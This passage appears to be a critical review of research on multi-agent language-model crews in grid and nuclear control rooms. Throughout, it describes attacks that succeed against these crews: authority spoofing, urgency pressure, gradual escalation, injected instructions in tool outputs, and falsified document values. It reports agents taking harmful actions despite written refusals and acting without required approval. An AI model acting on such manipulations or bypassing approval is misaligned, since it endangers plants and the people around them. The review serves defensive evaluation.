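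GridAnchor itself is the software layer that checks the three agents' messages before an action reaches the grid. It starts from residuals, the amounts by which quantities that physics ties together disagree. For example, the power that enters the grid at the substation must equal net consumption plus losses:

residual = measured substation power − (forecast net consumption + losses)

If the forecast is 6 megawatts, the losses are 0.2 and the meter shows 9, the residual is the unexplained 2.8 megawatts. Other residuals compare estimated voltages with measured ones, or the voltage the dispatcher expects with the one a simplified grid model predicts. A small neural network uses the residuals to give every claim a suspicion score.

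To decide which scores are high enough to flag, GridAnchor compares each one with the scores of n correct claims of the same kind:

p = (1 + number of correct claims with a score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If nine of 999 correct claims score at least as high as the new claim, p is 0.01. Flagging every claim with p of 0.05 or less gives false alarms on at most 5% of correct claims, if the new claims resemble the old ones. In operation, GridAnchor also corrects for testing many claims at once, aiming for no more than 10% of its flags to be wrong on average.

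On steps without an injected error, the false-alarm rate was 5.07%, almost exactly as intended. It rose to 16.7% for correct claims that shared a time step with a false one, and on steps with an injected error, an average of 47% of the flags were wrong. A false claim disturbs the residuals of the correct claims physically linked to it, so the alarm shows that something is wrong much more reliably than it shows which claim is wrong. Finding the responsible agent is also hard. Blaming the first flagged agent in the chain was right in 64.5% of the steps with an injected error, and a trained classifier was right in 82.2%.

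When a message is flagged, GridAnchor replaces suspicious forecasts with the last verified values, runs the estimator again, and replaces any voltages that are still suspicious with reconstructed ones. It then asks the dispatcher for a new action. If the dispatcher's new message is also flagged, an optimiser makes the smallest change to the action that keeps all predicted voltages at least 0.67 percentage points inside the permitted range. With GridAnchor, the step that had reached 106.7% ended at 104.3%.

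The researchers chose the margin to cover 95% of prediction errors, and it covered 95.6% in the tests. When the forecaster or the estimator made errors, it covered only 84%, because the repair then relied on a poorer estimate of the voltages.

With GridAnchor, no node left the permitted range during 16 simulated test days. Without protection, 0.07% of readings (one per node and time step) were out of range. Two much simpler detectors, combined with the same repair, reduced this to 0.0002%, which was not statistically significantly different from GridAnchor's result. A filter that corrected every action without detection also prevented all violations, but it curtailed 50 megawatt-hours of renewable energy, compared with 32.7 with GridAnchor. Most of the safety benefit therefore seems to come from the repair, while detection mainly avoids unnecessary curtailment.

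GridAnchor scored 0.846 for detection on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the strongest of the six ordinary detectors scored 0.837, a difference within the margin of error. A method that compares the answers of several independently trained models scored 0.874 once it had the same tolerances as GridAnchor.

GridAnchor scored lowest on outdated messages, at 0.224. An hour-old message can be coherent because all its values were once true together, so it has little effect on the residuals. On slow drifts, GridAnchor scored 0.438. Without any injection, it flagged only 27% of the forecaster's own false load claims, because a wrong load at one node hardly changes the measurements elsewhere.

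### How the structure of the team matters

The grid agents in GridAnchor always work in the same order, so it cannot show whether another arrangement would spread fewer errors. Two general studies compare arrangements, but neither covers industrial plants.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared six frameworks for building teams of agents. Two arrange the agents in a chain, two in a star (a central agent exchanges messages with the others) and two in a mesh (agents broadcast to each other). They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent did, including in teams with reviewers or quality checkers.

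They describe the spread much as one would describe an infection. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the false claim in round t. Then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

The product runs over the agents j whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that one of them passes the false claim on in a round, and δ is the rate at which agents drop it. For the mesh, the fitted β was 0.37, so an agent that hears the claim from one colleague has a 37% chance of adopting it in that round. With two colleagues the chance is 1 − 0.63², or 60%, and with four it is 84%. If all four are repeating the same original mistake, they provide no more evidence than one.

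The fitted δ was between 0 and 0.025, so agents hardly ever corrected themselves. According to the model, a small error grows at first if β × ρ > δ, where ρ (the spectral radius) measures how densely the agents are connected. In a mesh of four agents that all read each other, ρ is 3, so with β = 0.37, β × ρ is 1.11, far above δ. The criterion fails for a strictly one-way chain, where ρ is zero and the predicted growth is therefore zero, but an error can still travel from the first agent to the last.

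In the two star frameworks, how far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. An error planted in the central agent reached 100% of the team, while one planted in an outer agent reached 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors are harder to correct later. Their measurement shows only that the error appeared in more rounds when the correction came later, which is nearly true by definition. It doesn't show how much work the correction took.

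*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of coordinating four agents in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. A central orchestrator can assign the tasks, the agents can take fixed turns, or each agent can choose which one acts next. The study tested ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old. Each model faced 50 cases of every attack. The table gives the attack success rate in one framework, AutoGen, averaged over the ten models.

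| Source of the trouble | Orchestrator | Fixed turns | Handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in a tool's output | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| One agent returns false or useless results | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Two agents contradict each other on purpose | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Two agents collude | 4% | 13% | 3% |

The orchestrator halved the success rate of prompt injection through tool outputs, but made almost no difference when a member of the team returned bad results. That second case is the closest of these to a malfunctioning diagnostic agent. The attack counted as successful if it led to a misleading output or a failed task, not physical harm. A language model did most of the judging, and its verdicts on this attack matched human labels reasonably well, with an F1 score (a measure of agreement) of 80%.

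Kavathekar and colleagues also report higher safety scores for a second framework, CrewAI, than for AutoGen, and attribute the difference to CrewAI assigning tasks in advance. Much of the difference comes from one small Llama model that often refused requests. The six other models tested in both frameworks average about 30 out of 100 in CrewAI's orchestrated teams and 31 in AutoGen's.

The researchers also tested a compromised agent that relied on persuasion alone, and it failed with every model and arrangement. This is consistent with the rapid spread that Xie and colleagues found, because their agents only had to accept a plausible fact, whereas the persuasive agent had to talk the other agents into doing something harmful. A plausible wrong fact is probably the greater danger for a plant crew, since a wrong temperature can lead an agent to take a harmful action that looks reasonable.

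The grid study's low figure, 3 episodes out of 257, counts unsafe actions, while the 100% infection that Xie and colleagues found in text-based teams counts agents that relied on the error. The grid agents also received new measurements every 15 minutes, which gave them information that didn't depend on each other's messages. A team that discusses a plant without rereading its instruments would lose that advantage.

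### Crew communication in TEAM-SimHRA

Xiao and colleagues simulated the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl with three agents in control-room roles of high, medium and low authority. They aimed to reproduce the behavior of the human crews and did not measure the effect of communication.

Every run used the same shared dialogue, and no run changed who could read or write what. A language model scored how far the crew suppressed safety concerns. The score was 100% in all 42 valid runs, so it cannot explain why some runs went differently from others. The setup also partly produced this score, because the role prompts described tendencies such as deference to authority, and a hidden moderator sent private corrections when a junior agent challenged a superior in a way that did not fit the historical record.

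The moderator also stepped in when agents reached the correct diagnosis too early. In the runs that met all the historical criteria, the simulated delay at Three Mile Island averaged 134.8 minutes, compared with 138 in reality, but this match is much less impressive given that the moderator was preventing faster diagnoses. In pilot runs without the moderator, the agents found the problem sooner than the real crew had. They may have recognised a famous accident from their training data, so their speed is weak evidence of how well agents would communicate during an unfamiliar fault.

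### Evidence for better messages

The evidence that typed fields help catch errors is indirect. GridAnchor can compute a residual from a number with a known quantity, place and time, but not from a remark that the voltage looks rather high. In a single comparison, its detection score fell from 0.875 to 0.773 when the researchers removed the residuals. GridAnchor also caught all 18 cases in which the dispatcher, without any injected error, misstated the power it was curtailing. This was possible because the format required the dispatcher to give a figure, which could be compared with its action. None of these studies compared typed messages with free text in the same crew, so the benefit of the format alone remains unmeasured.

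Provenance, a record of where each claim came from, has somewhat better support. Xie and colleagues built a message layer that splits every message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that agree and returns conflicting ones to the sender for correction. Depending on the setting, it either checks the remaining claims against outside evidence or forwards them tagged as uncertain. The layer kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. That figure is for the whole layer, so it doesn't show how much the record of sources contributed.

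A record of who sent each message is useful only if software writes it, because a sender's name in the message text can be false. In TAMAS, requests that falsely invoked an authority succeeded 82% of the time in teams with handovers.

Having agents state their uncertainty has so far been recommended but not tested on its own. The uncertainty tags in the message layer come closest to a test, but their effect can't be separated from that of the other checks. GridAnchor's agents state no uncertainty, and the suspicion scores come from outside the chain. An agent could also report high confidence in a wrong claim, especially if it has misread the evidence behind both the claim and the confidence.

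A time stamp can guard against outdated messages only if it records when the instrument took the reading. GridAnchor's claims already include a time, but an old value can still appear under the current time. The agent that sets the heater can't tell that the tank's thermometer reading is an hour old if the time stamp shows only when another agent repeated it.

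## Attacks on a simulated nuclear control-room crew

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an outside attacker could manipulate the five-agent nuclear crew described earlier. An attacking program sent the crew messages meant to make it endanger a simulated reactor. Depending on the model and the kind of test, between 9% and 38% of the attack sessions ended with the plant losing a function it needs to stay safe.

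This appears to be the only published experiment in which outsiders try to persuade a whole crew to cause physical harm and success is measured in a simulator rather than judged by a reader. The success rates are harder to interpret than they look, mainly because the paper doesn't report how often the crew loses control of the plant when nobody attacks it.

### A reactor made of text

The plant is a simple program that tracks 14 variables, such as coolant pressure, reactor power and radiation in the containment building. The plant starts at full power. At each time step, or tick, fixed rules update the variables according to the scenario and the crew's earlier actions. The crew can act on 11 subsystems, seven of which count as safety equipment.

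From these values the simulator works out the state of six critical safety functions. Real nuclear plants use such functions in their emergency guidelines.

| Safety function | Meaning | What the simulator monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivity control | The chain reaction stays under control | Reactor power, control rods, protection system |
| Core heat removal | Coolant carries heat away from the fuel | Coolant pumps, backup feedwater, water level in the steam generators |
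| Heat sink | The heat has somewhere to go | Steam system, condenser, water on the steam side |
| Coolant-system integrity | The coolant stays in its pipes | Pressure and amount of coolant |
| Containment integrity | The building around the reactor stays sealed | Pressure, temperature and isolation of the building |
| Radioactivity control | Radioactive material stays inside | Radiation levels and isolation |

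Each function is intact, degraded or lost. A run ends as soon as the plant loses any function, and only such a loss counts as a successful attack. A degraded function, an extra alarm or a dangerous request that the rules block does not count.

An attack counts as successful if an agent carries out the harmful action, even after writing a firm refusal. Agreeing with the attacker without doing anything harmful does not count. In TAMAS, by contrast, the verdict depends on how a language model interprets the conversation. Here, a language model scores individual turns only to help the researchers find where a session went wrong.

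Lee and colleagues describe the simulator as abstract and say their results concern the agents' behavior, not reactor physics. Most of the simulator's alarms depend on a single variable crossing a threshold, while operators in a real control room can compare far more instruments.

### How an attack session works

The attacker has four channels into the control room. It can act as an outsider who sends regulatory notices, public enquiries or requests for work, or as a false insider who claims to belong to management or maintenance. It can also act through a compromised supplier that sends advisories or drafts of revised procedures, or through a compromised auxiliary agent, a program outside the crew whose output the operators may consult.

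The attacker can't post on the crew's own message bus, read the role prompts, change a measurement or touch the controls. All the reported rates therefore measure persuasion through text while the instruments give correct readings.

A session proceeds in turns:

1. The attacking program, which runs on the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, receives a goal and a type of strategy. It sends one message through a channel.
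2. The agents discuss the message on their bus and may propose actions.
3. Low-impact actions take effect at once, those in higher authority classes need approval from a simple program that stands in for a human supervisor, and fixed rules refuse forbidden ones outright.
4. The simulator updates the plant and checks the six safety functions.
5. If the plant has lost one, the attacker has won. Otherwise the attacker receives a short summary of what happened and writes its next message, up to a limit of ten turns.

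The summary shows the attacker whether its message was blocked, which agents reacted, what mode the plant is in, how many alarms are active and whether any safety function changed. It also includes excerpts of up to 80 characters from the agents' messages. A real outsider would rarely learn this much, although a compromised agent inside the company might. The simulator also has a mode that shows the attacker everything, but the researchers did not use it.

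In each run, all five agents used the same model: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 4 26B or Qwen3.5 35B. These are small or mid-sized models that trade some ability for speed and low cost, and none is among the strongest of late 2026, although the paper calls them frontier models.

### Fresh attacks and replayed attacks

For GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the attacker wrote new messages in every session and adapted them to the crew's reactions. The researchers ran 36 groups of strategies twice in each of eight settings, which combined a normal start or an accident, guardrails on or off, and a safety adviser present or absent. After a few simulator errors, 574 valid sessions remained for each model.

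A second experiment sent the same recorded messages in the same order to every crew, so a difference in the results can't come from the attacker having better ideas against one model than against another. The replay set had 149 sessions.

| Model in all five roles | Fresh attacks that succeeded | Replayed attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 23.7% | 11.4% (17 of 149) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 8.7% (13 of 149) |
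| Gemma 4 26B | Not tested | 12.1% (18 of 149) |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Not tested | 11.4% (17 of 149) |

Under fresh attacks, Claude Haiku did much worse than GPT-5.4 mini. The 95% confidence intervals are 20–27% for GPT-5.4 mini and 34–41% for Claude Haiku, and they do not overlap. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat all 574 sessions as independent although the same 36 groups of strategies recur throughout. The researchers also ran each model with only one random seed (the starting value for a program's random choices), so the results do not show how much the rates would change if the whole experiment were repeated.

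In replay the order reverses, and Claude Haiku has the lowest rate of the four.

One reason is that a recording cannot adapt. If the crew asks an unexpected question, the next recorded message won't address it. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) shows how much this matters for single agents outside industry. The researchers resent 62 message sequences that had succeeded against one model, and 67.2% of the replays succeeded against the same model, compared with only 11.8% against other models.

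Replay therefore favors any model that did not face the original attacker, and in NRT-Bench the original defender was probably GPT-5.4 mini. Lee and colleagues do not identify it, writing only that some of the messages came from sessions against a "seed defender". But in one of the eight settings, they report, every recorded session that survived their filtering was a clear failure for the attacker. Under fresh attacks in that setting, GPT-5.4 mini lost a safety function in 1.4% of sessions and Claude Haiku in 43.1%, so the recordings fit GPT-5.4 mini far better. If this is right, the replay tested both models with messages written for GPT-5.4 mini.

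The researchers kept 217 of 574 recorded sessions and used 149 of those in the replay set. One of their filters dropped sessions with fewer than three attacker turns. Because a session ends when the plant loses a safety function, this filter would remove all attacks that succeeded with their first or second message, which are the ones most worth keeping.

They also dropped sessions with a middling score. The scores apparently came from the language-model judge, so its scoring affected which attacks the four crews faced, but not whether an attack counted as a success.

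The reversal may also be partly due to chance. GPT-5.4 mini lost 17 sessions and Claude Haiku lost 13, a difference of 2.7 percentage points with a margin of error of about 7 points. The replay results do not show that any of the four models is safer than the others.

The range of 8.7% to 12.1% comes from replayed attacks, which could not adapt, although the paper's abstract presents it as the result of adaptive attacks. For a plant owner worried about an attacker who reads the agents' replies, the more relevant figures are 23.7% and 37.5%, which are available for only two models.

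Even the lower range would be serious if an attacker could try repeatedly. At a 10% success rate per session, an attacker with ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. Real attempts would not be independent. A crew that resists one attack may resist similar ones, but an attacker can also learn from each failure.

### Which attacks worked

Lee and colleagues sort the attacks into four categories. In authority spoofing, the attacker poses as someone entitled to give orders, such as a manager, regulator or supplier. In gradual escalation, the attacker builds trust and context before making the harmful request. In urgency attacks, the attacker uses time pressure to make the crew skip its checks. In extraction, the attacker tries to draw out the agents' hidden instructions or to exploit them.

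| Category | GPT-5.4 mini, fresh | Claude Haiku, fresh | GPT-5.4 mini, replay | Claude Haiku, replay | Gemma, replay | Qwen, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority spoofing | 37.8% | 54.2% | 22.6% | 16.1% | 12.9% | 6.5% |
| Gradual escalation | 29.2% | 50.3% | 4.9% | 12.2% | 7.3% | 12.2% |
| Urgency | 18.9% | 34.5% | 8.3% | 4.2% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Extraction of hidden instructions | 9.0% | 10.6% | 13.8% | 3.4% | 10.3% | 6.9% |

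With fresh attacks, both models were weakest against false claims of authority. Such claims also had a high success rate in TAMAS. An agent that has learned to defer to the plant manager needs a way to verify the manager's identity.

The replay columns are much less reliable because they are based on 29 to 48 sessions per category. The 22.6% for GPT-5.4 mini represents seven sessions, and the 3.4% for Claude Haiku represents one.

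The researchers also report results for narrower goals. Impersonating the plant manager to obtain a high-impact action worked in 24.2% of fresh sessions against GPT-5.4 mini and 50.0% against Claude Haiku. Attempts to manipulate the approval step ended in a loss 37.5% and 49.2% of the time, respectively. That step was a rule-based program, so these two figures don't measure how well a human supervisor would resist. When the attacker used the compromised auxiliary agent to bring about a high-impact action, the rates were 28.1% and 47.5%. This is the closest the experiment comes to one agent misleading others. The paper gives no separate rates for the other three channels.

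Two of the paper's interpretations of these figures seem doubtful. The low rates for extraction may not show that the agents protect their hidden instructions well, as the paper concludes, because the rate is based on lost safety functions, and an agent could reveal its entire role prompt without affecting the reactor. The defence against masking alarms on the pressuriser, the vessel that keeps the coolant under pressure, was robust in the two models under fresh attack, where the success rates were 7.8% and 14.1%. But in replay, attacks with the same goal succeeded against Gemma in 7 of 18 sessions, so the paper's description of this defence as universally robust seems too strong.

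Some attacks tried to silence alarms that nobody may silence, such as the one for an emergency reactor shutdown. Of these sessions, 17.2% against GPT-5.4 mini and 42.2% against Claude Haiku ended with a lost safety function. Silencing the alarm can't have been the cause, because the fixed rules always block that action, with or without guardrails. Either the messages led the crew to do something else harmful, or they distracted it from something it should have done, or the plant would have lost the function anyway.

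### The missing run without an attacker

The last of these explanations is the most troubling one for the experiment as a whole. An attack session counts as a success if the plant loses a safety function during it, whatever the reason. To find the attacker's contribution, one has to run the same crew in the same scenario with no messages from outside and subtract:

effect of the attack = loss rate with the attacker − loss rate without the attacker

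Lee and colleagues write that the simulator records unsafe actions taken without adversarial input as baseline behavior, separate from attack success. But they report no loss rate for runs without an attack.

In half of the settings this may not matter much, because the reactor starts at full power with every safety function intact, no alarms and no fault, and the variables stay within their normal ranges unless somebody acts. A crew that only watched would presumably keep the plant safe.

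The other half begin with an accident. After 30 ticks, a small leak opens in the coolant system and sets off a series of alarms. The plant is in abnormal operation by tick 50 and then enters an emergency, with the coolant system's integrity degraded by about tick 80. The crew has to follow the right emergency procedure and authorise the injection of cooling water. A slow or confused crew could plausibly lose the plant even without an attack.

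Averaging the published rates over the settings gives a rough comparison. GPT-5.4 mini lost a safety function in 17% of fresh sessions with a normal start and 31% with the leak. Part of that gap comes from a single combination of defences that worked very well with a normal start; without it, the figures are 22% and 31%. The leak made almost no difference for Claude Haiku, which lost a safety function in about 37% of sessions with a normal start and 38% with the leak.

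The increase for GPT-5.4 mini may have occurred because the attacker exploited the confusion of the accident, or because the crew handled the leak badly by itself. If, for illustration, this crew lost a safety function in 20% of leak runs without any interference, the attacker would be responsible for about 11 of the 31 percentage points. If the background rate were 2%, the attacker would be responsible for nearly all of them.

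The sessions that started normally are therefore the better evidence of manipulation. They could still include some spontaneous mistakes, since language-model agents sometimes take unnecessary actions, as they did in the mixing-unit tests.

Work on a chemical process shows how high the failure rate can be without an attack. *OperAItor* (2026) put a simulated reactor and distillation column through 20 fault scenarios with no attacker. Without any agents, 18 of the 20 ended in a plant stop. When small language models proposed corrections and a further step checked them, the number fell to between 5 and 8 for three of the four models tested. A plant stop is less serious than the loss of a safety function. But if an attacker had been added and every stop counted as a successful attack, the measured success rate would have been at least 25%, even if the attack had no effect.

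Some tests of prompt injection routinely include this control. *LongPIBench* (2026), which covers long-document tasks, reports how often a model meets the attacker's goal when there is no attack. In two of its tasks, reviewing papers and summarising emails, the rate was 2–3%. The equivalent for the nuclear crew would be to run each scenario with the four channels silent, which would require no new attacks or changes to the simulator.

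### Whether long pressure matters

Lee and colleagues present sustained pressure over many turns as a main difference between their benchmark and older tests that use one harmful prompt. But they write in an appendix that almost all breaches happened within the first three of the ten turns.

This weakens the case that long campaigns are especially dangerous to a crew. If sustained pressure gradually lowered the agents' resistance, more crews should have failed in turns four to ten, since most were still running safely at that point. The simulator also accepts single-message attacks, which would allow a direct comparison, but the paper gives no results for them. The second and third turns may still matter a great deal, because the attacker has received feedback by then.

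Jain and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are stronger than the models in the nuclear crew, on 21 tasks. The attacker's first message succeeded 0–1% of the time. Within 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 7.9% to 16.8% of sessions, and the rate was still rising at the 15th.

The study's setup explains part of the difference. In the main experiment, the defender remembers nothing between rounds, so the 15 rounds are separate attempts by an attacker that keeps learning. In a smaller test, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 sessions, and one that couldn't won none. When the defender also remembered earlier rounds, the attacker's success rate dropped from 57% to 31%. The study also used tasks revised to let successful attacks emerge over several rounds, which makes early successes less common.

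The two studies suggest that persistence helps an attacker mainly by letting it learn about the defender. A plant could therefore limit what senders learn from a failed attempt. Breaches in the nuclear crew may have come early because its models were so easy to manipulate that the attacker had little left to learn after three turns.

### Repeating the experiment

Others will find the fresh attacks hard to repeat because the attacking program is proprietary. Replaying the recorded attacks requires only the messages and the simulator, and the researchers promise to release both. On 23 July 2026, the Hugging Face page for *NRT-Bench* listed no linked dataset.

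The paper's main text calls the 149 replayed sessions the test split, but its appendix lists them as the training split and gives 43 other sessions as the test split. The discrepancy does not affect the published rates, because the replay involved no training, but anyone who downloaded the test split to check those rates would be using the wrong sessions.

Some of the researchers work for AIM Intelligence. In a press release about another benchmark, AIM Intelligence (2026) describes its business as guardrails and red-teaming, which means simulating attacks to find weaknesses. The company therefore benefits if people believe that unprotected agents are easy to manipulate. However, the study also reports a finding that goes against this interest, which is that guardrails failed to protect one of the paper's two main models.

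No one seems to have independently replicated the results so far. Later work on electricity grids cites them but does not rerun the attacks. One of these papers, *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), notes that neither NRT-Bench nor the related grid studies falsify the evidence that both an agent and its gate rely on. It also mentions a US Department of Energy testbed for evaluating agents in operational technology, which may be a more realistic setting for repeating the attacks.

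A repeat of the experiment should also include a single agent. Lee and colleagues argue that an attacker succeeds by steering the whole team towards unsafe actions, but they never tested one agent with the same powers on the same plant. It therefore remains unknown whether five agents are harder to manipulate than one because they can question each other, or easier because an attacker can start with any of them.

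### Comparable tests in other industries

The tests closest to this one involve single agents or single models, and they measure something other than physical harm.

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) tested an assistant for electricity-transmission control-room operators on a model of the Greek grid. Fourteen of the 118 tasks were adversarial, covering twelve types of attack on the operator's requests, the returned data and the supporting services. Over five repetitions, the main model tried to use a forbidden tool 15 times under attack, and a rule layer outside the model stopped every attempt. Without that layer, the model acted without waiting for approval in all 45 runs that involved an action needing it. Most of those runs were ordinary operator requests, so this result does not measure how often attacks succeed.

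Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, attacked models that write industrial documents, including maintenance work orders and chemical hazard summaries. The experiment involved no plant. Of 3,000 injections, 65.1% succeeded. A program counted an injection as successful if a telltale piece of text appeared in the document. Success rates ranged from 89.7% for a small Qwen model to 10.7% for a Claude Sonnet model, which the paper names as version 4.6 in one place and 5 in another.

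Success there too depended on the kind of attack. Open commands to override the model's instructions succeeded least often, at 47.7%. Instructions to replace a true value with a false one worked best in every task and succeeded in 97% of attempts on maintenance orders. Even the Claude model, which never obeyed an override, accepted 45% of the falsifications. Watson and colleagues suggest that these attacks work because a request to correct a figure looks like normal work. The result supports the earlier finding that a plausible wrong fact spreads through a team more easily than an argument for doing harm. A crew that takes readings from a falsified maintenance order could receive a false value long after the attack.

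*TwinGridShield* (2026), a power-grid paper, used a random generator to propose grid actions that would test a safety check. Of these actions, 84.2% were unsafe, and the paper warns against reading this figure as an attack success rate for any real model.

There seem to be no tests of this kind in building management. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of language models in heating, ventilation and cooling, found no system that lets a model take safety-critical actions without human oversight. It lists security among the topics the field has not yet addressed, although these models read manuals and work orders in which an attacker could plant text.

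These results don't show how the strongest current models would perform in the nuclear control room. The best hint comes from *On Task, Off Track* (2026), which tested newer models as single agents on office-style tasks, including the widely used AgentDojo set. On AgentDojo, attacks with a fixed goal succeeded less than 1% of the time against both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. When the attacker instead aimed for an incorrect result close to what the agent was already doing, the success rates rose to 13.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4% for Claude Opus 5 in one attempt, and to 32.4% and 7.5% within three. Attacks that aimed for a similarly close but harmful result succeeded less often, at 5.7% and 2.8% within three attempts.

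A slightly wrong setpoint closely resembles the adjustments the crew makes all day. Stronger models would probably refuse most of the crude attacks that worked on GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku, but they may be much less reliable when the attacker asks for an ordinary adjustment with the wrong number in it.

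## Guardrails, reviewing agents and human approval

In NRT-Bench, a setpoint request with the wrong number has to pass several defences before it changes the plant: guardrails (policy layers that allow, change or block a message or action), a reviewing agent that advises the crew, and an approval step for high-impact actions. Lee and colleagues tested the guardrails and the reviewing agent. One combination almost eliminated losses of a safety function for GPT-5.4 mini but gave Claude Haiku 4.5 no measurable protection.

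### What a guardrail can act on

Most of the guardrails are fixed rules, which work only if the software can detect a definite condition. For example, a rule that requires a second agent to approve high-impact actions has no effect unless the software recognises that an agent is requesting one.

| Guardrail | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sender check | Compares a message's signature with a list of valid ones | A known sender |
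| Role policy | Checks whether a role may request an action of a given authority class | A recognisable action and the agent's role |
| Two-person check | Requires a second party's consent to high-impact actions | A recognisable action |
| Procedure check | Requires the agent to cite an operating procedure | A recognisable action and a citation |
| Urgency rule | Requires disclosure when a request relies on time pressure | A request recognisable as urgent |
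| Veto channel | Lets the safety adviser block a decision | An adviser that objects |
| Bypass lock | Blocks the silencing of protected alarms and the bypassing of safety equipment | A recognisable action |
| Document lock | Blocks changes to operating procedures | A recognisable attempt to edit one |
| Rate limit | Caps the number of messages from one sender | A count for each sender |
| Combined setting | Switches on all the others | Nothing further |

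Ten is a generous count. The last entry is only the sum of the other nine. The bypass lock and the document lock forbid actions that the simulator's authority rules refuse anyway, even with every guardrail off. The veto channel is idle when there is no adviser, and a cap of five messages per tick is unlikely to stop an attacker who sends one message per turn. Switching the guardrails on therefore mainly adds the first five rules in the table to a crew that already had some protection. Lee and colleagues tested only all or none of them, so their results can't show which rule does the work. (Anyone who reuses the benchmark should go by the rules' names, because the paper numbers them differently in its main text and its appendix.)

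The procedure check requires a citation, but it can pass a bad request when an agent cites a real procedure that doesn't apply to the situation. Attacks that cited a procedure out of context ended in a loss in 14.1% of fresh sessions against GPT-5.4 mini and 15.9% against Claude Haiku. Attacks that sought a high-impact action without a citation succeeded in 10.9% and 31.2%, respectively. These figures combine sessions with and without guardrails, so they measure the crew's weakness more than the check's.

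The attacker doesn't know any valid signature at the start, so the sender check alone should have stopped most of its messages. Yet with all guardrails on, GPT-5.4 mini still lost a safety function in 20.2% of sessions and Claude Haiku in 38.5%. Background accidents are unlikely to explain this, at least for Claude Haiku. Its losses depended heavily on the kind of attack, so the content of the messages mattered and many of them probably reached the crew. Lee and colleagues don't report how many messages the check blocked or how the rest got through.

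### The safety adviser and its four modes

The crew's reviewing agent, the safety adviser, can work in one of four modes:

- Absent: the crew works without an adviser.
- Advisory: the adviser gives its opinion but can't veto anything.
- Soft veto: the adviser can block a decision, and the senior reactor operator can override the block by recording a reason.
- Binding veto: nobody can override the block.

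Lee and colleagues tested only the first two, so their experiment measures the effect of adding an adviser to a crew, but not the effect of giving that adviser more power. More power would not necessarily be safer. A mistaken veto does little harm during normal operation, but during a coolant leak an attacker could try to persuade the adviser to veto the injection of cooling water. If the veto were binding, the senior operator could not override it.

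It's also unclear whether the adviser could only give advice in advisory mode. The full set of guardrails includes the veto channel, and Lee and colleagues describe the GPT-5.4 mini adviser as vetoing requests. If it could veto whenever the guardrails were on, the sessions with both defences tested a stronger adviser than the sessions with the adviser alone.

### The eight settings

The table shows the share of fresh attack sessions in which the plant lost a safety function. Each figure covers about 72 sessions.

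| Start | Guardrails | Adviser | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Off | Absent | 26.4% | 38.2% |
| Normal | Off | Advisory | 18.1% | 33.3% |
| Normal | On | Absent | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| Normal | On | Advisory | **1.4%** | **43.1%** |
| Leak | Off | Absent | 23.6% | 40.8% |
| Leak | Off | Advisory | 40.3% | 33.3% |
| Leak | On | Absent | 29.2% | 44.4% |
| Leak | On | Advisory | 29.2% | 33.3% |

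The figures in bold amount to one lost session for GPT-5.4 mini and 31 for Claude Haiku. Lee and colleagues describe this as a thirtyfold gap under identical defences and attacks, but the attacks differed because the attacking program wrote new messages for each model, as the paper explains elsewhere. Some of the gap may come from the attacker happening to find better arguments against Claude Haiku, but chance alone can't plausibly account for a difference of 30 sessions out of 72.

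### What the guardrails changed

The effect of the guardrails is the loss rate with them on minus the rate with them off, in settings that are otherwise the same:

| Settings compared | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal start, adviser present | −16.7 points | +9.8 points |
| Normal start, no adviser | −5.6 | −4.9 |
| Leak, adviser present | −11.1 | 0 |
| Leak, no adviser | +5.6 | +3.6 |
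| Average | −6.9 | +2.1 |

According to the paper's results table, the 11.1-point drop occurred in the leak with an adviser. The text assigns it to the leak without one, where GPT-5.4 mini's losses actually rose by 5.6 points. The error matters because Lee and colleagues go on to conclude that the direction of the effect depends on the model and not on the setting, but in the table each model has at least one increase and one decrease.

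Most of these changes are too small to interpret. For two loss rates p₁ and p₂ from 72 sessions each, the 95% margin of error on their difference is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √[ (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / 72 ]

Claude Haiku's rise from 33.3% to 43.1% amounts to seven sessions. Its margin is 16 points, so the data are easily consistent with no effect. GPT-5.4 mini's fall from 18.1% to 1.4% exceeds its margin of 9 points, but none of the other six changes exceeds its own. The true margins are probably wider, because the sessions are not fully independent.

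The data do support the narrower claim that the guardrails affected the two models differently in one setting. With a normal start and an adviser, the effects differed by 26.5 points, with a margin of about 18. In that setting, a plant owner who had measured the benefit with GPT-5.4 mini and then switched to Claude Haiku would have been wrong to assume that it carried over. But averaged over all four comparisons, the effects differed by 9 points, with a margin of about 10. These results don't establish that guardrails make Claude Haiku, or any other model, less safe. Lee and colleagues write in their discussion that the largest effects need confirmation with repeated seeds.

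They suggest the difference arose because guardrails respond only to recognisable structures, such as action requests, citations and escalations, and Claude Haiku put more of its harmful output into unstructured prose. They call this explanation plausible but give no count of such messages.

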